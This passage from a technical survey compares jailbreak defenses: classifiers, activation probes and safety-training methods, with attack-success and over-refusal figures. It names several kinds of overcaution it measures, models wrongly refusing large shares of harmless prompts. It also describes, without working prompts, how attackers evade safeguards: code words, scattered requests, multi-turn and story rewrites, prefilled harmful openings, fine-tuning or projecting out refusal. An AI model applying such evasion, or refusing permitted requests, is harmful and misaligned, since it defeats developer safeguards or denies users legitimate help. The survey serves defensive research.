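Commercial developers have more varied data and can test their classifiers on real traffic. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past the system by scattering a request through harmless material or by having the model reply in code words. The new classifier reads the prompt and reply together, so it can use the prompt to interpret the code words.

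To reduce costs, the final system first runs a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects. The probe averages its scores over neighboring tokens, so one alarming word is less likely to trigger it. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines that classifier's score with the probe's. The table shows the results for each version when paid attackers asked it about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

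| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability. Nobody found an attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions. The counts are too small to rank the three newer systems, since even at the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced only about four vulnerabilities. Expert attackers outside the main program found attacks on the third system that worked on all the questions. The share of traffic refused includes correct refusals, and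 nearly all traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so that share isn't a false-alarm rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

Google DeepMind's results for cyberattacks show both kinds of error more fully. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same model prompted to act as a classifier.

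| Prompts | Probe that averages all tokens | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts, flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions that resemble attacks, flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks, missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts, missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns, missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
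| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe fails on long prompts because harmless text dilutes the signal. If 100 tokens score +10 and 99,900 score −1, the average is about −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The selected probe instead uses the highest average over any ten neighboring tokens. But when a probe looks for the highest score, a longer prompt creates more chances for a false alarm. One probe of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

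Using a full language model to read the text didn't prevent it from mistaking harmless questions for harmful ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged more harmless security questions than the selected probe did. Using the language model only when the probe was uncertain gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The work informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

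Some false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around its classifiers for Claude Fable 5, which block a request unless it looks very clearly safe. At launch, Anthropic acknowledged that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. For Fable 5.1, it reports fewer false alarms than at that launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but the safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5. A wide margin can make a system safer without making it better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, because it blocks the cases that are hard to tell apart.

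### When a second classifier helps

How much protection a classifier adds depends on whether it fails on the same inputs as the model. If each misses 10% of attacks independently, only 1% get past both, but if the same cue misleads both, the full 10% may. Anthropic's combined system benefits from using a probe and a separate classifier that make different errors. Although the two learned from similar data, their scores on attacks agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

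A probe on the model's own activations can detect harm that is represented there but doesn't change the model's response. It helps little when the model fails to interpret the request correctly. In that case, a classifier that can decode the request or compare it with the finished reply adds information that was missing from the model's initial decision about whether to comply.

A separate safety classifier trained mostly on stock refusals adds much less judgment about harm, because its output can depend on wording that doesn't affect the harm. Developers can test for this by varying the form and the content of a harmful reply separately. The output of a classifier that assesses consequences should change only when the content changes.

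## Training safety behavior that does not rest on shortcuts

Chat models can learn the same kinds of shortcuts as guard models, and developers have tried several ways to train these shortcuts out. One approach spreads refusal over more of the model or more of the reply, which gives an attacker more to disable but doesn't change what refusal depends on. Other methods are meant to change that, either by tying refusal to the model's recognition of harm or by having the model write a judgment before it answers.

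### Spreading refusal over more attention heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, first measured how concentrated refusal is in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each of 50 harmful requests, they scored every attention head by the size of its output along the refusal direction r at the last token:

score = |head output · r| / |r|

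In Llama-2, several attention heads ranked near the top for every request. Switching off a moderate number of the model's 1,024 heads, starting with the highest-scoring ones, sharply increased the share of harmful replies. The score ignores the sign of a head's contribution, so some of these heads may have made refusal less likely, and refusal could depend on even fewer heads than were switched off.

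Their remedy is attention head dropout (AHD). While the model trains on harmful requests, AHD randomly switches off half the heads and doubles the output of the rest to keep the average total unchanged. The model can't rely on any one head, because each is missing half the time. The training data consists of 256 harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, each paired with the model's own reply:

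loss = 0.2 × (loss on harmful requests, half the heads off) + 0.8 × (loss on harmless requests, all heads on)

After this training, the share of harmful replies rose much more slowly as the researchers switched heads off. The table shows results before and after training for three kinds of attack and for harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | Evolved prompts succeed | Optimized suffixes succeed | Random search succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
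|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 79.1% → 81.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% → 1.3% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 62.6% → 60.2% |
| Qwen-7B | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 54.3% → 54.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% | 14.5% → 13.3% |

Scores on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding fell by at most 2.5 points. But the researchers compared the trained models only with the originals, not with models given the same training without dropout. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the protection comes from spreading refusal over more heads and how much from the extra examples. The slower loss of refusals when heads are missing is better evidence that dropout spread refusal over more heads.

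The last column shows that Llama-2 wrongly refused about 80% of these harmless requests both before and after AHD training. AHD made the model's existing refusals harder to disable, including the mistaken ones.

### Spreading refusal over more of the reply

Refusal training acts mainly on a reply's first few words, so another way to add redundancy is to extend its effect further into the reply. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, do this by changing the order of the examples in preference training. Ordinary preference training compares the model with a fixed reference copy:

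gain = log(P(safe reply) / P_ref(safe reply)) − log(P(unsafe reply) / P_ref(unsafe reply))

Training increases the model's gain over a reference model, but the training signal weakens as the gain grows. Staged-Competence divides training into three stages and replaces the reference with the current model after each one. This resets the gain to zero and restores the training signal.

The stages run from easy to hard pairs. To score difficulty, the researchers have the untrained model answer each prompt, then measure whether its answer is closer in meaning to the safe or the unsafe reply. Each stage also starts with its easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones. At step t of T, roughly √(t/T) of the stage's pairs are available, so the easiest half is available a quarter of the way through.

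The researchers also had to clean the data. In one popular dataset, 82.2% of the replies marked as better were unsafe, because annotators had only chosen the safer of two replies. In another, 87.2% of the replies marked as worse were safe. Only 10,931 of 92,840 pairs remained after filtering.

To see how far into a reply the training reached, Kumar and colleagues measured how much it reduced the probability of each token in 200 unsafe replies:

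suppression = log P_untrained(token) − log P_trained(token)

Across three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, average suppression at tokens 20 to 100 was 3.3 with ordinary preference training and 9.0 with Staged-Competence. With natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely under ordinary training and about 8,100 times less likely under Staged-Competence. When an attacker supplied the first 20 tokens of a harmful reply, the models continued with harmful content 23% of the time on average, down from 45%.

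Harmful replies to harmful requests without an attack fell from 23.5% to 9.9%. Growing the pool of pairs without resetting the reference achieved about 70% of that reduction, while resetting the reference with shuffled pairs achieved about a third. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by only 0.9 to 3.0 points, and refusals of harmless prompts stayed near 1% or below.

The paper emphasizes that harmful replies fell most for kinds of harm that were rare in the training data, from 29.7% to 7.5%, compared with a fall from 16.5% to 4.4% for common kinds. In relative terms, both rates fell by about three-quarters, so the protection worked about equally well on less familiar topics. This doesn't show whether the protection depends on a general understanding of harm or on features that harmful requests share.

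*Any-Depth Alignment* protects later parts of a reply without changing the model's weights. At regular intervals, software inserts the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. Safety training has taught the model to refuse right after these tokens, so inserting them can trigger a refusal partway through a reply. The software either lets the model write up to 20 more tokens and checks for a refusal, or uses a probe to read the activations at the inserted tokens. If the check finds no sign of harm, the software discards the inserted text and the reply continues.

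The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B stopped after the researchers supplied the first 500 tokens of a harmful reply. The ranges cover four benchmarks.

| Defense | Harmful replies stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% |
| Training to recover from harmful openings | 47–61% |
| Inserted tokens, check for a refusal | 79–94% |
| Inserted tokens, probe | 99.7–100% |

The probe wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. A formatting cue triggers the check, but the result seems to depend on the text. Activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the start of the reply and separated as it grew longer. A probe at the inserted tokens was also more accurate than one at the last word the model had written. The test is easier than judging a request, though, because 500 tokens of openly harmful text leave little doubt about the conversation's purpose.

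### Tying refusal to recognized harm

Since some attacks lower the refusal signal without lowering the harm signal, a model might resist them better if the two signals rose and fell together. *HARC* trains models toward this. It measures p_harm, the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the request and the harm direction, and p_refusal, the similarity between the activation at the end of the template and the refusal direction. Harmful prompts incur a penalty when either value is below a margin m:

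penalty = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

With m = 0.5, a prompt that scores 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for refusal has a penalty of 0.4. Harmless prompts are penalized when either score is above zero. The same rules apply to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply, in case the harm shows up in the activations only once the model starts writing. Two further terms train the model to write refusals and to keep its replies to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

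The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same harmful and harmless examples. Attack success is the average over four attacks.

| Measure | Original | Fine-tuned | Coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, attack success | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, success when code hides the request | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless XSTest prompts refused | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |
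| Llama-3.1-8B, average ability score | 66.8 | 64.7 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, attack success | 63.2% | 25.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, success when code hides the request | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmless XSTest prompts refused | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average ability score | 71.4 | 63.0 | 71.7 |

The drop in mistaken refusals matters as much as the drop in attack success. One competing method cut attack success on Qwen to 1.9% but refused every harmless XSTest prompt.

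According to the paper, sharing the data isolates the effect of coupling, but the fine-tuned models were also trained without the term that preserves replies to harmless prompts. That term could account for much of the difference in ability and over-refusal. The penalty doesn't strictly couple the signals, because it pushes each one up on harmful examples and down on harmless ones without requiring that one cause the other. But the two directions became more parallel in the layers the method trained, so some coupling seems to have emerged.

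Coupling can only strengthen recognition that already exists. Even after training, harmful requests hidden in code produced activations much like those of harmless prompts. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the code attack still succeeded 24.2% of the time, while the other three attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time.

### Training for the same verdict without the template

A model can also respond to the wrong cue, such as the format of its training examples or a few alarming words. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models for both shortcuts. It measured a "template gap", the drop in safe responses to harmful prompts when the chat template was removed but the request was kept. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the gap and over-refusal both rose in the first 40 steps. The gap then narrowed while over-refusal kept rising, which suggests that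 the model shifted from relying on the template to relying on sensitive words.

To make words less useful as a cue, the researchers mask each word of a harmful request in turn and measure how much this changes the probability of the refusal. They then have another model write harmless requests that contain the most influential words, and pair them with helpful answers. To make the template less useful, they train the model to give the same safe reply when it can't attend to the template:

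loss = loss(safe reply, full prompt) + α × loss(safe reply, template masked)

In reinforcement learning, they apply the second term only to replies that a judge rated safe. The table shows the effect of each change on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

| Training | Harmful prompts handled safely | Template gap | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 1.2 points | 1.7% | 67.7 |
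| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 99.9% | 6.5 points | 74.3% | 63.9 |
| With template masking | 99.3% | 2.6 points | 70.0% | 63.0 |
| With harmless look-alikes | 98.4% | 12.9 points | 28.7% | 65.1 |
| With both | 97.1% | 3.6 points | 31.0% | 65.8 |

Each change reduces the shortcut it targets but does little about the other. The look-alikes doubled the template gap, apparently because the model relied more on format once words became less useful. The position-ID gap addressed a similar problem in role separation by giving the model a reliable cue. DeShortcut-Align instead removes unreliable cues, which requires identifying them first.

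Adding harmless examples to the training data matters more than choosing the best words to build them around. When the experiment used supervised fine-tuning, harmless look-alikes built around random words from harmful requests cut over-refusal from 48.7% to 35.3%, and those built around the most influential words cut it to 28.0%.

The results support a weaker claim than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the trained model evaluates harmful intent, because the model still refuses 31% of harmless prompts that the original model almost always answered. The template test also closely resembles the training, which masks the same tokens. Three attacks that the training didn't imitate are a more informative test, and the model resisted them 97.7% of the time, compared with 92.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

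### Drafting an answer before deciding

A useful answer usually reveals the purpose of a request, even when the request hides it. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to make requests easier to judge. With its method, Answer-Then-Check, the model first summarizes the answer it would give, then checks the summary against a safety policy, and finally writes a reply, which is the only part the user sees.

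The researchers built 80,426 training examples. A model without safety training wrote the answers to harmful requests, and other models summarized and analyzed them. About 29,000 examples look like jailbreaks but ask for something harmless, so a rule of refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak would fit the data badly. Examples about self-harm contain supportive replies instead of refusals. Two judge models rated the resulting replies above flat refusals in 88 to 95% of comparisons.

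The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison model was trained on 262,000 examples from the main source of Answer-Then-Check's prompts, and most of those examples had no drafts or checks.

| Measure | Original | Comparison model | Answer-Then-Check, fine-tuning | Answer-Then-Check, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of repeated rewriting | 73.8% | 67.1% | 30.4% | 3.2% |
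| Success of a tree search over prompts | 57.5% | 39.6% | 15.0% | 0.3% |
| Average over all tests | 49.9% | 28.3% | 9.5% | 0.7% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 6.4% | 5.2% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Average ability score | 61.9 | 54.5 | 59.8 | 57.6 |

The Answer-Then-Check format itself seems to help. A version trained on 63,000 examples from the same source as the comparison model's data still resisted several attacks better than that model. In a Qwen model, the extra writing raised the time for a set of math problems from 58 to 77 seconds, but a version that skips the check for ordinary questions took 62 seconds.

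The reinforcement learning version works best, but probably not for the reason that motivated the method. Its reward also requires the draft to be safe, and Cao and colleagues report that its drafts rarely contain harmful content, even under attack. If the draft doesn't show what a harmful answer would say, the check has little to detect, so the model must usually recognize the problem before or while it drafts. This makes the reasoning safer to show to users, but we learn less from the written check about how the model reached its decision.

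### Whether the written assessment drives the reply

An explicit judgment protects the model only if the reply follows from it. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. Its model writes a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. The method targets attacks that spread a request over several turns. It puts the decision near the start of the output because the first words have an outsized influence on the rest.

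A fixed decision line also makes the reward simple, because the researchers already know which training conversations are harmful:

reward = 1 if the final decision matches the conversation's label and a reply follows, otherwise 0

If a reply were not required, the model could earn the reward by writing "refuse" and stopping. In the table, each model's first row is an average over five safety benchmarks, and its second row covers only the benchmark with human-written attacks.

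| Measure | Original | Format without training | Format with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, safe replies | 59.9% | 66.3% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safe replies to attacks written by people | 38.0% | 44.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless XSTest prompts refused | 10.0% | 8.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, safe replies | 46.1% | 71.8% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, safe replies to attacks written by people | 22.3% | 46.9% | 75.2% |
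| Qwen3-8B, harmless XSTest prompts refused | 7.2% | 14.8% | 26.4% |

Ma and colleagues showed that the reply depends causally on the decision by overwriting the decision and letting the model continue. Forcing a "refuse" decision made every reply safe, even before training. Changing the decision could make replies safer or less safe, although training also made the replies themselves more resistant to a wrong decision.

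This dependence is largely content-agnostic. Forcing the word "refuse" works much like forcing "I cannot", which made base models refuse, and it would presumably work just as well on a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe.

The evidence that the assessment drives the decision is weaker. When the researchers trained a model without the decision line, safety fell on every benchmark, and for human-written attacks it fell below that of the original model. Leaving out the assessment reduced safety much less but led to more mistaken refusals. Apparently, the model can make most of its decisions without writing an assessment, and the assessment mainly helps it avoid refusing harmless requests. A direct test would replace the assessment with one that argues for the opposite conclusion and then let the model decide.

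Over-refusal also rose on a second benchmark, where refusals of harmless prompts went from 30.0% to 54.4% in Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% in Qwen. The training data may explain why. The harmless conversations matched the harmful ones in length and surface form, but they came from a general chat dataset and seem not to have been chosen for dangerous-sounding topics. A model could then earn most of the reward by refusing whatever sounds dangerous. Having a model write down its decision makes the decision easy to read and reward, but does not prevent the model from relying on a shortcut like this.

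On Llama-3.1-8B, the main versions of *HARC*, Answer-Then-Check fine-tuning and ShallowDefend all had average attack success rates between 9% and 10%. The tests used different attacks, so the similar rates are weak evidence that the methods are equally robust. The first two methods reduced refusals of harmless XSTest prompts, while ShallowDefend doubled them, so a low attack success rate is also weak evidence that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

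### Whether redundancy is enough

Spreading the refusal signal across more attention heads makes it much harder to remove by disabling heads. If ten heads contribute equally and an attack disables eight, only 20% of the signal is left. If 100 heads contribute equally, disabling eight leaves 92%. But in both cases all the contributions point along one direction, so projecting that direction out of the residual stream removes the whole signal. And if the model doesn't recognize a disguised request as harmful, all 100 heads may fail to produce the signal.

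Redundancy may still be enough for many purposes. Most adversaries can send only text and have limited resources, so a defense that makes attacks much harder will stop many of them. AHD brought most of the tested attacks close to zero without increasing over-refusal, while several methods aimed at judgment did not. Developers also lack a reliable way to train a model to judge consequences. The methods that come closest still depend on a harm signal that can miss encoded requests, or need someone to identify the shortcuts in advance.

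This argument is strongest when the model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and attacks work by suppressing the result. Redundancy can then protect a correct classification, but it doesn't help when the model misclassifies a request, as with the harmless requests that Llama-2 kept refusing. A developer could also combine the approaches by tying refusal to recognized harm and then spreading it over many attention heads.

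### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defense on a fixed set of attacks can make it look stronger than it is, because those attacks may have exploited the weakness that training removed. Developers have tested some methods more thoroughly than others against attackers who adapt to the defense.

| Method | Attacks that adapt to the defended model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staged-Competence | Three attacks optimized again for each trained model, on 40 harmful tasks | Average success over these and two other attacks fell from 37.4% to 20.9% |
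| Answer-Then-Check | Four attacks that change their prompts in response to the model | Repeated rewriting still worked 30.4% of the time after fine-tuning and 3.2% after reinforcement learning |
| *HARC* | None designed around the coupled directions | The paper calls such tests necessary before strong claims about deployment |
| ShallowDefend | None; the researchers replayed scripted conversations | The paper names adaptive attackers as an open limitation |

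Huang and colleagues tested AHD with the published code for each attack, including a search guided by the model's own output probabilities, but they don't make clear whether they re-optimized every prompt for the retrained models. All of these results come from the teams that developed the methods, who may not look as hard for weaknesses as an outsider would.

Even the adaptive attacks mostly treat the model as a black box that either complies or doesn't. An attacker who knew how the defense worked could target its weak point. Against Answer-Then-Check, the attacker might use a request whose short summary reveals less than the full answer. Against ShallowDefend, they might use text that resembles the model's own assessment, since imitations of a model's reasoning have made other models comply.

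An attacker with access to the weights can remove some defenses by fine-tuning the model. *HARC* reports that fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples undid its protection. The paper suggests that its narrow change to the model preserves the model's abilities but is also easy to reverse. Even harmless fine-tuning can undo some defenses. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested a model trained to recover from harmful openings by supplying the first 100 tokens of a harmful reply. Fifty steps of ordinary instruction training cut its refusals from 90% to 10%. The probe at the inserted template tokens still caught over 99% of such replies after 1,000 steps, and about 90% after fine-tuning on harmful replies.

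Removing the refusal direction from the residual stream is a harder test for methods that spread refusal out than switching off selected heads. Huang and colleagues used the direction to choose which heads to switch off, but removing it would affect every head at once. Coupling might make this edit more damaging, because it makes harm and refusal more nearly parallel in the trained layers, so removing one direction could weaken both signals. The main experiments in Staged-Competence start from "abliterated" models, whose refusals had already been removed, and training brought many of those refusals back. This shows that a developer can restore refusal after its removal, but not that the restored refusal would survive a second attempt to remove it.

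The probe in *Any-Depth Alignment* still works after fine-tuning because it reads the model's activations and doesn't depend on the model acting on them. But it protects the model only on the developer's servers, because anyone who runs their own copy can leave the probe out.
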